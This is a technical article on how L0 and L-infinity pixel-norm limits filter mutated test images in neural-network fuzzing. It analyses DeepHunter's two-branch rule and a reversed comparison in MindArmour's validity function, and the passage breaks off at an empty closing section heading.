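# Limiting pixel changes with L0 and L-infinity norms in neural network testing

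## How test images are mutated and how pixel norms measure the change

In neural network testing, a limit on pixel changes is a rule for discarding altered test images that differ too much from the original. Testers of image classifiers need such a rule because computers produce test images by the thousand and nobody looks at most of them. Two common measures are L0, the number of pixels that changed, and L-infinity, the largest change to any one pixel. Both are easy to compute, but neither accounts for what the picture shows.

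### Images, classifiers and the missing answer

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Research in this field often uses three image collections. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of ten kinds of object, such as cats and airplanes, each with 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs of a thousand kinds of object, commonly used at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

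An image classifier is a function that maps an array of pixel values to a label. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label on its list and returns the label with the highest score. Developers fit the network to images that people have labelled, then measure how often it is right on labelled images they held back. The result is only as reliable as the held-back set, and Riccio and Tonella (2022) observe in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that large, representative labelled sets are often too expensive to collect. They also point out a problem that ordinary software does not have. A square-root function can raise an error when given a negative number, but a classifier of animal pictures accepts any array of the right shape, so it labels a photograph of a car as an animal without warning.

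Testers make a new image, called a mutant, by altering a seed, which is an image with a known label that the network classifies correctly. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), a testing tool for neural networks, uses eight alterations. Four are pixel-value transformations (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), which change pixel values in place. The other four are affine transformations (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation), which move the pixels.

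Xie and colleagues test networks by fuzzing, a method taken from conventional software testing. A fuzzer picks a seed from a pool, mutates it many times, runs the program on every mutant, reports the failures, and returns the interesting mutants to the pool. In ordinary software, a mutant is interesting if it makes new parts of the code run. For a network, Xie and colleagues look instead at which neurons (its elementary computing units) became active, and how strongly. Later rounds may mutate the returned images again, so a long series of mild alterations can turn a picture into a grey smear.

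Ordinary fuzzers mostly look for crashes, but a network that mistakes a 5 for a 6 does not crash. To identify the mistake, the tester needs the correct label for the mutant, which nobody has supplied. Software testers call this the oracle problem. They usually solve it by reusing the seed's label. If the seed was a 5 and the alteration was slight, they treat the mutant as a 5 and count any other answer as an error. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) does not require the seed's correct label. It compares the network's answers for the seed and the mutant, on the reasoning that if they differ, at least one must be wrong.

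Both shortcuts assume that the altered image still shows the original digit. If the alteration has turned the 5 into a 6, a network that answers "6" is right, and the tester records a correct answer as a defect.

### Four distances on a 3 by 3 image

To measure an alteration, subtract the seed from the mutant position by position. This gives a list of differences d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, where n is the number of values in the image. The common distances are four ways of boiling that list down to one number:

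- L0 = the number of positions i where dᵢ ≠ 0
- L1 = |d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|
- L2 = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)
- L-infinity = the largest of |d₁|, |d₂|, …, |dₙ|

L1 is the total amount of change, and L2 is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Both come from the formula Lp = (|d₁|^p + … + |dₙ|^p)^(1/p), where d₁ to dₙ are the differences in pixel values and p is 1 or 2. As p grows, the largest difference dominates the sum, and in the limit only that difference remains, hence the name L-infinity.

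Take an invented grey image of nine pixels, a bright vertical stroke on a dark ground that could pass for a very small "1", and a mutant of it:

```
seed               mutant             difference
20  200  20        24  200  20        +4    0    0
20  200  20        20  188  20         0  -12    0
20  200  20        20  200  17         0    0   -3
```

Three pixels differ, so L0 = 3. The total change is L1 = 4 + 12 + 3 = 19. The Euclidean distance is L2 = √(16 + 144 + 9) = √169 = 13. The largest single change is L-infinity = 12. Other mutants of the same seed give quite different profiles:

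| Mutant of the stroke | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small changes (above) | 3 | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Every pixel 12 steps brighter | 9 | 108 | 36 | 12 |
| Centre pixel painted out (200 to 20) | 1 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Whole stroke moved one pixel to the right | 6 | 1,080 | 441 | 180 |

Brightening the image changes every pixel by a small amount, so L0 is as large as it can be and L-infinity is small. Painting out the centre gives a small L0 and a large L-infinity, and it also breaks the stroke in two. Moving the stroke puts the image far from the seed on L1 and L2, and not much closer on L0 and L-infinity, although it is clearly the same stroke. All four distances compare pixels at the same position in the two images, so they exaggerate any change that shifts the picture sideways.

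L0 is not really a norm, because a norm must scale with the differences, doubling when they all double. Doubling the differences in the example to 8, 24 and 6 raises L-infinity from 12 to 24 and L2 from 13 to 26, but L0 stays at 3 because three pixels still differ. The general formula also fails at p = 0, where the exponent 1/p would mean dividing by zero. L0 is still called a norm because, without that outer exponent, each nonzero term tends to 1 as p shrinks towards 0, so the sum becomes a count of the nonzero differences. Some mathematicians put "norm" in quotation marks here, but most people in machine learning don't.

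For colour images, L0 can count either pixels or colour values. Brightening one grey pixel changes its red, green and blue values, so L0 is 1 if it counts pixels and 3 if it counts colour values. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes L0 as a number of pixels, but gives its maximum for a 32 × 32 image as 3,072, which is the number of colour values in an image with only 1,024 pixels. Confusing the two counts can change a test's result. Suppose a rule treats a change as small when it affects fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 51 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. A mutant with 20 brightened grey pixels is within that limit, but a program that counts colour values and still compares the count with 5% of 1,024 gets 60 and finds that the same mutant exceeds it.

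L-infinity has a milder version of the problem. It can mean the largest change in any single colour value or the largest overall change in any pixel's colour. For a pixel whose three values change by 3, 4 and 12, the first measure gives 12 and the second, using Euclidean length, gives 13. *Multiscale geometrical and topological learning in the analysis of soft matter* (2025), a physics paper that compares video frames, gives a general formula of the second kind.

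L-infinity also depends on the pixel scale. Sharif and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, so the L-infinity of 12 in the example becomes about 0.047 on their scale, while L0 stays the same. Loose wording in the literature can also mislead readers who want to reimplement a rule. For example, *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reuses DeepHunter's limits but describes L0 as "the maximum pixel change", which sounds like L-infinity.

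Equal distances between pixel values need not look equal. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) illustrates this with 2,000 random pairs of colours, each pair exactly 30 units apart in red-green-blue values. In CIELAB, a colour space intended to make distance follow perceived difference, the same pairs are between 3.0 and 38.1 units apart. Researchers have built perceptual measures such as SSIM, VIF and LPIPS to follow human judgement of whole images more closely than pixel distances do.

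### Imperceptible, valid and label-preserving

People who limit pixel changes may be after any of three properties, and papers often slide from one to another.

A change is imperceptible if people notice no difference between the seed and the mutant. A mutant is valid if people still recognise it as the kind of input the classifier is meant for. Riccio and Tonella count a mutant as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. A mutant is label-preserving if people give it the same label as the seed, and only then is it safe to reuse the seed's label for the mutant.

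If a seed image is clear, a mutant made by an imperceptible change is also valid and label-preserving, because people who cannot tell two pictures apart will label them alike. This fails when the seed is a scrawl that nobody can read, since an indistinguishable copy is just as unreadable and so is neither valid nor label-preserving.

The reverse inference fails all the time. The stroke that moved one pixel to the right is valid and keeps its label, and anyone can see that it moved. Validity can also stand alone. Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on photographs of house numbers, always starting from the digit 5, and one of the resulting images looked to people like a perfectly good 1. It was no freak. Among the house-number images that people accepted as valid, on average only 38% still carried the original label, so in most of these supposed failures the network had not been shown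 a 5 at all. (Realism is a separate matter again: a digitally altered dog can look absurd and still be recognisable as a dog.)

A single question to human assessors can test validity and label preservation separately. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) describes a study in which assessors chose either one of the possible classes or an option such as "Not a handwritten digit". Choosing any class meant that the image was valid, and choosing the seed's class meant that the label was also preserved. The researchers deliberately left out automatic validity checkers because these only test whether an image resembles the training data, so they would accept a well-formed 1 that started as a 5. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also counts "Unsure" answers and treats a high share of them as a sign that the images may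 be outside the valid domain.

A small pixel distance does not guarantee that people will still label an image the same way. Sharif and colleagues manually edited images of handwritten digits, changing only about 4% of the pixels, and people then gave the original label 3% of the time.

A limit on pixel changes can make two kinds of error when it filters mutants. A false acceptance keeps a mutant that people find meaningless or would relabel, and a false rejection discards one that they would have accepted under its old label. Suppose a tester allows at most two pixels of the small stroke to change. This limit keeps the image with the hole in the middle, which is a false acceptance if people no longer read it as a "1", and discards the uniformly brighter image, which is surely a false rejection. A limit of 50 on L-infinity avoids both errors but wrongly discards the image with the moved stroke.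 Riccio and Tonella use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" when they compare automatic checkers with people, but they apply them only to validity, so they don't count a valid image with a changed label as a mistake.

The word "imperceptible" is confusing because papers use it in nearly opposite senses. In research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier while still looking right to people, an imperceptible change is one that people cannot see. Sharif and colleagues use the word this way, as do Guo and colleagues, whose testing tool aims for imperceptible differences. In *DeepHunter*, Xie and colleagues give "images imperceptible to the human eye" as an example of the meaningless mutants that their fuzzer should discard. They evidently mean images in which people can no longer make anything out, for which "unrecognisable" would be a better word.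 A reader who assumes the adversarial sense will wrongly conclude that the fuzzer discards the mutants that look most like the original images.

### What a tight limit costs and what a loose one lets in

Xie and colleagues explain that a very small change leaves the mutant almost identical to the seed, so it stays meaningful but is unlikely to reveal an error. Larger changes reveal errors more easily, but when the change is very large those errors are more likely to be meaningless. As a compromise, they allow changes of any size when few pixels are altered and only small changes when many are.

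One of their runs shows that changing images too little can fail to expose any errors. They fuzzed a CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-20, for 24 hours under each of six definitions of an interesting mutant. Five of the runs produced between 6,100 and 7,900 distinct images that the network got wrong, and the sixth produced none. Under that definition, the fuzzer soon stopped finding mutants interesting enough to return to the pool, so every later mutant was only one mild step away from an image already there, which was not enough to make the network fail.

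Mutants that are nearly identical to their seeds can still expose failures. Guo and colleagues kept their mutants extremely close to the seeds and still collected 366 that changed the network's answer. They inspected all of them and found none whose identity had changed. Their search uses the network's gradients, which show the direction in which each pixel should move to push the answer towards another label, so it can find failures where random changes to brightness and blur would find hardly any. Riccio and Tonella accept that images with slight pixel changes score well with human assessors, but object that such tests stay close to their seeds and may leave large regions of valid input untested. They also doubt that many of these images resemble anything a working camera would record, and consider them more useful for security testing than for checking ordinary function.

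*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports what happens when a limit is loosened, although the limit is not a pixel norm. A generative model creates the test images itself, and a setting restricts how far it may stray from its typical output. With no restriction, human assessors accepted only 11 of 25 failure-inducing images (44%) as valid examples of their class, even on MNIST, the easiest image collection in the field. The rest were no use as tests, and the generator used 42 seeds for every accepted image. At the best setting, the share accepted rose to 80%. The samples were small and there were only two assessors, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

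Tightening the limits further did not always raise acceptance. On CIFAR-10, acceptance fell slightly when the limits were tighter than the best setting for MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it peaked at a tighter setting than on MNIST. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) makes the stronger claim that no perceptual constraint applies to all images, since the features that make a car recognisable are irrelevant to a portrait.

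## DeepHunter: any change to a few pixels, or a small change to many

DeepHunter's rule has one branch for mutants with few changed pixels and another for mutants with many. The preprint that describes the tool, *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), gives the rule in this form for a seed s and a mutant s′:

- if L0(s, s′) < alpha × size(s), then L-infinity(s, s′) ≤ 255
- otherwise, L-infinity(s, s′) < beta × 255

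Size(s) is the number of pixels in the image, and alpha and beta are fractions between 0 and 1. No pixel value can change by more than 255, so the upper line doesn't limit how large a change may be. A mutant therefore passes if less than a fraction alpha of its pixels change, however large the changes are. Otherwise, every change must be small.

The branches suit different mutations. Brightness, contrast and blur alter most of the pixels in a photograph, so these mutants nearly always have to meet the beta limit. Noise can change a few pixels drastically, such as from black to white, and even one such pixel would break the beta limit. The alpha branch accepts these mutants on the assumption that a few stray pixels do not hide what a picture shows. A slight change across the whole picture should not hide it either, because the outlines stay in place.

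The preprint gives no values for the fractions alpha and beta. *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the same tool and links to its code, but mentions neither the fractions nor the two norms. Huawei (2019) chose alpha = 0.02 and beta = 0.2 for MindArmour, a software library whose fuzzer cites DeepHunter. Those values are enough to calculate what the rule permits on real images.

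### Fifteen pixels, or fifty levels

With beta at 0.2, the limit on each change is 0.2 × 255 = 51. The change must stay below that, so whole pixel values may move by at most 50 levels. This figure is the same for every image, while the number of pixels that may change freely grows with the image:

| Image | Pixels | 2% of the pixels | May change freely | If more change, each may move by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
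| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 15.68 | 15 | 50 levels |
| CIFAR-10 picture, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 20.48 | 20 | 50 levels |
| ImageNet photograph, 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 1,003.52 | 1,003 | 50 levels |

Changing 15 pixels can be enough to turn one handwritten digit into another. In some people's writing, a 5 differs from a 6 only by a gap at the lower left. If that gap is five pixels high and three wide, filling it with white changes exactly 15 pixels, and DeepHunter's rule accepts the result. The rule also accepts a digit with 15 white specks scattered over the background, which nobody would misread. It counts changed pixels regardless of where they are, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. It would still have rejected most of the hand edits that Sharif and colleagues made, since 4% of a digit is about 31 pixels, twice the number the rule allows to change by any amount.

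On a photograph, the limit of 1,003 pixels is large enough for a tester to replace a whole object. The largest square patch that fits is 31 × 31, or 961 pixels, and the tester may replace it with anything. In a street scene, the tester could swap a red traffic light for a green one or paint out a distant pedestrian. Higher resolution does not shrink the patch relative to the image, because a square that covers 2% of an image always measures about 14% of the image's side. Counting colour values instead of pixels makes little difference, as long as the program counts size(s) in the same way. The patch has 2,883 colour values, which is still under the limit of about 3,010, or 2% of the photograph's 150,528.

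In a very small image, even a one-pixel change has to meet the L-infinity limit. For the nine-pixel stroke, 2% of the size is 0.18, and any change makes L0 at least 1, so all its mutants have to meet the 50-level limit. The version with three small changes and the evenly brighter one both pass, with an L-infinity of 12. The stroke with the hole in it and the one that moved sideways both fail, with an L-infinity of 180.

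### The shape of the accepted set

The word "otherwise" makes the rule look like a choice between two tests, but it amounts to an "or". A mutant passes if it has few changed pixels *or* if all its changes are small. In set notation, with n for the number of pixels, the accepted mutants of a seed s are

{s′ : L0(s, s′) < alpha × n} ∪ {s′ : L-infinity(s, s′) < beta × 255}

A mutant fails only if it breaks both limits. Joining the limits with "and" would make the filter far stricter, because a mutant would need both few changed pixels and small changes. Even a faint brightening of the whole picture would then fail.

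An image with only two pixels is small enough to draw. Let both have the value 120 in the seed, let beta be 0.2, and let alpha be 0.6, so that one of the two pixels may change freely. Each point in the diagram is a possible mutant, with the value of one pixel across and the value of the other upwards:

```
 255              |
                  |
                  |
 170         ###########
             ###########
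 120  -------#####s#####--------
             ###########
  70         ###########
                  |
   0              |
      0     70   120  170    255
```

The square contains the mutants in which neither pixel has changed by more than 50 levels. On each of the two lines through the seed, one pixel keeps its original value and the other can take any value. Mutants in the four empty corners fail. For a 784-pixel digit, the square becomes a 784-dimensional box, and the lines become flat regions of up to 15 dimensions that extend outside it.

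With this shape, a point halfway between two accepted mutants may fail. In the diagram, (240, 120) and (120, 240) both lie on the lines and pass, each with one pixel changed by 120. Their average, (180, 180), fails even though each of its pixels has changed by only 60.

Two changes that are each acceptable can also fail when a tester combines them. A tester may paint 15 background pixels of a digit white, or brighten the whole digit by one level. A mutant with both changes fails because far more than 15 pixels have changed, so no pixel may differ by more than 50 levels, and the white ones do. Once a few pixels have changed by more than 50 levels, the image can therefore hardly take any further change in brightness, contrast or blur.

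The seed is at the centre of both regions. An exact copy of it has L0 = 0 and passes, because the rule sets only maximum distances. A tool can produce such a copy by, for instance, darkening an image that is already black. These copies are harmless but waste a run, because a network that labelled the seed correctly will give its copy the same label.

The 50-level limit protects images with strong contrast but not faint ones. A mutation can lower the brighter of two pixels by up to 50 levels and raise the darker one by up to 50, so the difference between them can shrink by up to 100. A white stroke on a black background starts with a difference of 255 and keeps at least 155, which is still easy to read, but an edge of 100 levels or less can disappear.

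If the highest and lowest pixel values in an image differ by no more than 100, the rule allows a mutant with no edges at all. Suppose a photograph taken in fog has values from 80 to 180. Setting every pixel to 130 changes none of them by more than 50, so the rule accepts a uniform grey rectangle as a mutant. In a colour image, the same holds for each channel separately, and the result is one flat colour. If the values differ by 101, making them all equal would change some pixel by at least 51, which the rule doesn't allow.

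If two still fainter pictures have all their pixel values between 100 and 150, no pixel in one can differ from the matching pixel in the other by more than 50. If one shows a dog and the other a ship, the dog picture passes as a mutant of the ship picture.

A fuzzer that applies random blur and noise could realistically turn an image grey, though it will not produce a picture of a dog. Each blur pulls every pixel towards the average of its neighbours, so repeated blurring gradually removes detail. In the foggy photograph, blurring can produce a completely flat image if the overall average is close to 130. If the average is 100, the brightest pixels would have to fall by 80, so the rule would stop the blurring before the image became flat.

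### How DeepHunter builds a chain of mutations

Each new mutation adds a link to a chain that starts at the seed. The mutation algorithm in the preprint works roughly as follows:

1. Take an image from the pool, together with the reference image on record for it. For an untouched seed, the reference image is the seed itself.
2. Choose a transformation at random. If the image has not yet gone through an affine transformation, all eight are available. If it has, only contrast, brightness, blur and noise remain.
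3. Choose a strength at random and apply the transformation.
4. Compare the result with the reference image under the two-branch rule.
5. If the result passes, keep it as a mutant. If the transformation was affine, also record a new reference image.
6. If the result fails, throw it away and try again from step 2, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Comparing each new image with the reference image instead of the previous image in the chain prevents drift. Suppose the tool brightens a digit by 40 levels in each round. Each image differs from the one before it by only 40 levels, so a comparison with the previous image would allow every round, and after six rounds a black background would be nearly white. After the second round, however, the image differs from the seed by 80 levels, so the rule rejects it. The chain can still grow through milder changes or changes that partly cancel out.

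Affine transformations need separate treatment because even a small shift produces large pixel distances. DeepHunter therefore needs to compare a transformed image with a reference image transformed the same way, but this comparison doesn't measure the transformation itself. If DeepHunter rotated a digit by 20 degrees five times and rotated the reference image with it each time, the digit would pass every comparison despite having turned 100 degrees.

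DeepHunter avoids this by allowing at most one affine transformation in the whole chain. Xie and colleagues call the strategy conservative and justify it by saying that, in their experience, several affine transformations in a row tend to produce invalid images. They allow pixel-value transformations any number of times. The cap of one affine transformation and the strength of that transformation together limit how far pixels can move, just as the two norms together limit how much pixel values can change.

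Outside evidence suggests that the limit on the number of affine transformations matters a lot. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* compares images from several tools and attributes the likeness between DeepHunter's mutants and their originals to this limit. DeepTest, an earlier tool with no such limit, can apply affine transformations repeatedly to one image, producing what the paper calls "an aberrant output". The comparison comes from researchers with a competing tool. They also used automatic similarity scores instead of human judges because there were too many images to inspect by hand.

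Other tools have dealt with movement more simply. *DeepEvolution* (2019) applies all the pixel-value transformations first and then a single affine one, also to avoid meaningless images. With this order, a tester could check pixel distances before anything moves and would not need a second reference image, but *DeepEvolution* checks its mutants with SSIM instead. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* keeps DeepHunter's two-branch rule but mostly avoids affine transformations because they may make an image unrecognisable. It mainly changes contrast, blur and brightness, each at several strengths, and also alters parts of an image to get more variety. Leaving out most affine transformations removes the problem of a changing reference image, but it also removes nearly all the tests of how a network handles tilted or shifted objects.

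In the preprint, DeepHunter makes more mutants from images in the pool that have changed less, because they have a higher "mutation potential". This saves attempts. An image that is already 45 levels brighter than its reference can get only 5 levels brighter before it reaches the 50-level limit, so many of the random changes that the tool tries on it will fail.

### Two accounts of the reference image

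The preprint defines the reference image after an affine transformation in two inconsistent ways. Definition 2 uses the image produced by the affine step, including any earlier changes to brightness, contrast, blur or noise. Algorithm 2 instead gets the reference image by applying the same affine step to the original seed, which has none of those changes.

The two accounts give the same image if the affine step comes first in the chain. They differ if the tool has changed pixel values before that step. Under the definition, the reference image then includes those earlier changes, so the comparison no longer counts them and the tool can use the whole limit a second time.

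The nine-pixel stroke shows how much difference this makes. Let a tool reduce its contrast, shift it one pixel to the right (filling the empty column with the background value), and reduce the contrast again:

```
seed            less contrast     shift right       less contrast
20  200  20     70  150  70       70   70  150      110  110  110
20  200  20     70  150  70       70   70  150      110  110  110
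20  200  20     70  150  70       70   70  150      110  110  110
```

The first loss of contrast changes every value by 50 levels, which is just within the limit. Under the definition, the shifted image in the third grid then becomes the reference. Flattening it to 110 changes every value by only 40 levels, so the rule accepts a blank grey square as a picture of a stroke. Under the algorithm, the reference is the seed shifted to the right, with rows of 20, 20 and 200. The blank square fails because it differs from this reference by 90 levels at every pixel.

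The same thing can happen in full-size images. Under the definition, a pixel can end up 100 levels from its original value instead of 50. An image whose values span up to 200 levels, as many ordinary photographs do, can therefore fade to uniform grey. In a digit image, 15 pixels can change by any amount before the affine step and another 15 after it. Those 30 pixels are 3.8% of the image, close to the share that Sharif and colleagues altered when they made people change their minds, although they chose their edits for that purpose and a fuzzer doesn't choose its noise that way. A tool can also combine changes that the rule otherwise keeps separate, such as adding 15 white specks before a rotation and brightening the whole image after it. The limit resets only once because the tool allows only one affine step.

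If DeepHunter also measures mutation potential against the reference image, the problem gets worse. The image and its reference are identical immediately after the affine step, so DeepHunter would treat an image that had nearly reached its limit like an unmutated seed and give it many new mutations.

The algorithm's version is closer to the purpose of the rule because it removes only the effect of the movement, but it is still inexact. When software rotates an image by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, the new pixels fall between the old ones, and the usual method (bilinear interpolation) computes each new value as a weighted average of four neighbours. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two images, so L-infinity stays the same or shrinks. But L0 can grow, because each altered pixel affects about four new ones. A digit with 15 altered pixels may have about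 60 after a rotation, and if enough of them still differ from the reference by more than 50 levels, the next mutation will fail even if it changes almost nothing.

Algorithm 2 applies the two-branch rule to every new mutant, including one that an affine step has just produced, before the reference image is updated. The moving reference was meant to avoid this comparison. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel changes many more than 15 pixels by more than 50 levels, so a program that followed Algorithm 2 literally would discard nearly every shifted digit. Smooth photographs of sky or water would pass more often. Checking affine mutants this way is probably a mistake in the preprint, because it would leave the four affine transformations with little use on digits. A reimplementation based on the preprint should exempt the affine step from the comparison and then apply the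 same transformation to the unmodified seed.

### The 98% figure and a "3" inside a frame

Xie and colleagues presented DeepHunter at ISSTA, a conference on software testing, in July 2019. According to the abstract, their mutation strategy produces valid tests with the same meaning as the seed "by up to a 98% validity ratio". The figure therefore refers to mutants that are valid and also keep the seed's label.

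"Up to" means 98% was the best of several results. The abstract does not give the others, or state who judged the images, how many they judged, or what they had to decide. In a slightly different version of the text in the conference programme, Xie and colleagues report "a 98% validity ratio" without the "up to", so readers who see only that version could mistake the best result for the typical one.

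Even if 98% of mutants keep their label, the share of reported errors that are real can be far lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fuzzer makes 10,000 mutants and 9,800 of them keep their label. If the network gets 1% of those wrong, the fuzzer finds 98 real errors. The other 200 mutants no longer show what the seed showed. If the network's answer changes on half of them, the fuzzer reports another 100 errors, all false alarms, which make up more than half of the 198 reports. The share of label-preserving images among the reported failures is therefore more useful than the share among all mutants.

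DeepHunter's error counts may include images that no longer match their label. In their 2019 tool paper, Xie and colleagues started from 500 correctly labelled digits and ran the fuzzer for 2,000 rounds on LeNet-4, a small network for handwritten digits. The fuzzer reported 2,096 errors when it used newly active neurons to decide which images to keep, and 390 without any such guidance. The paper doesn't mention anyone checking the images behind these numbers. Guidance may well find more weaknesses, but guided runs may also build longer chains of changes that end further from the seed, where more of the images have lost their label, and the counts don't separate these two effects.

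A public web page by the DeepHunter team, *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, illustrates one of the reported failures. It shows the 14 successive mutations that turn a handwritten "3" into an image on which the network fails. In that final image, dots surround the digit and form what the team describes as a dotted rectangle or a zero. The team considers this a strength of guided fuzzing, since random mutation would rarely produce such an image. They call all the intermediate images benign, probably meaning that the network still recognised them, and note that some look the same although they differ.

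The two-branch rule allows a frame of this kind. A square frame 22 pixels wide, enough to enclose a digit, has 84 pixels along its edge. With alpha at 0.02, 15 pixels can change by any amount, which is enough to put a white dot on about every sixth pixel of the frame. If the dots are no more than 50 levels brighter than the background, the rule does not limit their number.

Whether the picture exposes a real error depends on what people see in it. Someone who sees a "3" with dirt around it will count any other answer as an error. Someone who sees a dotted zero with a scribble inside may accept "0", and a third person may say it isn't a digit. The team's description mentions both the "3" and the zero. L0 and L-infinity give the same values whether the dots form a ring or are scattered across the background.

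## MindArmour: the same rule as written in code

MindArmour is a library of security and privacy tools for MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building and training neural networks. MindSpore's *AI Model Security Testing Design* explains that the library's fuzzer searches for images that activate more neurons. The fuzzer filters mutants with the two limits from Xie and colleagues, but one comparison in the filter is reversed. As a result, on images with values from 0 to 255, it keeps heavily altered mutants that the rule should discard and discards lightly altered ones that the rule should keep.

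### The validity function, line by line

The filter is a short Python function named `_is_trans_valid`. It begins with a docstring, a description for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. In release 1.5 of MindSpore's MindArmour library, the docstring describes DeepHunter's rule correctly: if fewer than 2% of the pixels change, they may change by any amount; otherwise, every change must be below 51 levels.

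The working lines come after the docstring:

1. Set the answer to "not valid" for now.
2. Set the two constants, 0.02 and 0.2.
3. Subtract the mutant from the seed and flatten the result into one long list of differences.
4. Take the length of that list as the size of the image.
5. Count the differences that are not zero (L0) and find the largest one, ignoring its sign (L-infinity).
6. If L0 is *greater* than 2% of the size, accept the mutant as long as L-infinity is below 256.
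7. If L0 is not greater than that, accept the mutant only if L-infinity is below 51.

Step 6 contradicts the docstring. Two 8-bit values can differ by at most 255, so the check for a difference below 256 always succeeds, and every mutant with many changed values passes. DeepHunter's rule contains the same check but applies it to mutants with few changed pixels, whereas MindArmour applies the strict limit to those mutants.

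This is almost certainly a mistake. Replacing the ">" in step 6 with "<" gives the rule in the docstring, and nobody would deliberately limit heavily altered images only with a check that always passes.

For a handwritten digit, the dividing line falls between 15 and 16 changed pixels:

| Mutant of a white digit on black | L0 | L-infinity | Docstring | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed by 60 levels | 1 | 60 | accept | reject |
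| Fifteen background pixels painted white | 15 | 255 | accept | reject |
| Sixteen background pixels painted white | 16 | 255 | reject | accept |
| Black and white inverted | 784 | 255 | reject | accept |
| Every pixel replaced by mid-grey (128) | 784 | 128 | reject | accept |
| Black background raised by 40 levels | several hundred | 40 | accept | accept |

Inverting the digit replaces each pixel value v with 255 − v. The difference, 255 − 2v, is odd and therefore never zero, so all 784 pixels change. The code accepts this mutant and the blank grey square, but it rejects a digit with one pixel changed too slightly for most people to notice.

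The reversed filter can also accept a mutant because it is more damaged. The digit with one pixel changed by 60 levels fails, but if a tester changes another 15 pixels by one level each, L0 rises to 16 and the mutant passes. Under the docstring's rule, raising either distance can never turn a rejection into an acceptance.

The mistake is easy to overlook, perhaps because the docstring and the code agree when no value changes by more than 50 levels (the last row of the table). Mild changes in brightness, contrast or blur therefore don't reveal it. For stronger changes, the code always gives the opposite answer to the docstring.

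### Left unfixed through several rewrites

An early version of the fuzzer from Huawei has the same docstring, thresholds and reversed comparison. MindSpore's source code page, *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing 源代码*, shows that the reversal was still in the main development branch (master) in February 2026. No comment beside the function describes the reversal as a known problem or a deliberate choice.

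The developers reworked the code around the validity function. In the early version, the fuzzer made a batch of mutants from one image, and once it had rotated or shifted one of them, it allowed only pixel-value transformations for the rest of the batch. This was a mistake because the remaining mutants started from the unmoved image. Release 1.5 fixes it by resetting the restriction for every mutant. The developers later expanded the list of mutations from 11 to 18 but did not change the validity function.

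One of the additions is salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. DeepHunter's first branch suits this noise, but the reversed code discards an image of a digit with ten white specks on its black background and keeps one with two hundred specks.

The master branch also has a second fuzzer, `SensitivityMaximizingFuzzer`, which inherits the validity function and the code that creates mutants. It makes one mutant per seed in each round. If that mutant fails the check, the program returns the unaltered seed instead and counts it among the test results. The main fuzzer does the same when all the mutants in a batch (20 by default) fail. These copies test nothing, but the network's correct answers on them raise its reported accuracy.

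### Images scaled to the range 0 to 1

The limits of 51 and 256 are meant for pixel values from 0 to 255. Neural networks usually train on smaller numbers, and Huawei's *data_processing.py*, a helper file for MindArmour's examples, multiplies MNIST pixel values by 1/255. On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, no pixel can change by more than 1, so every mutant that stays on the scale passes both branches and the reversal makes no difference.

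The example in the master branch's documentation has this problem. It fills its test images with random numbers between 0 and 1 and passes them to the fuzzer. A user who follows the example gets a filter that accepts everything, including an inverted digit, a blank square and a picture of something else.

On this scale the limit should be 0.2. CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures of a hundred kinds of object, needs another value because the same helper file divides its pixels by 255, subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides the result by a number close to 0.2. A change of 51 levels then becomes about 1, and the widest possible difference is about 5. The caller has to supply the scale because the filter cannot reliably determine it from the pixels, since a very dark 8-bit image may also contain only zeros and ones.

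Scaling can also distort L0. If a program converts pixel values from a 0–1 scale to a 0–255 scale and back, rounding can leave tiny differences in pixels that nobody meant to change. MindArmour counts every nonzero difference, so the image could appear to have changed almost everywhere. Ignoring differences smaller than half a grey level would prevent this.

Unsigned 8-bit integers cause a different error because they cannot hold negative numbers. Subtracting 101 from 100 wraps around and gives 255 instead of −1. If both images use this format, a pixel that has become one level brighter appears to have changed by 255. MindArmour's function does not convert the images to floating-point numbers before subtracting, which would prevent this error.

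### Colour values instead of pixels

MindArmour flattens a colour image into a single list, so it counts colour values, although its docstring refers to pixels. It takes the size from the same list, so the count and the size use the same unit.

The two ways of counting still give different results when a mutation changes only one channel. In a CIFAR-10 picture, DeepHunter's rule lets 20 pixels change freely. With the comparison corrected, MindArmour's count would let 61 of the 3,072 colour values change, and these could be the red values of 61 different pixels. MindArmour's limit would therefore be up to three times as loose for noise applied to each channel separately, but effectively the same for changes to whole grey pixels, since 20 pixels account for 60 values.

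### Small changes that add up

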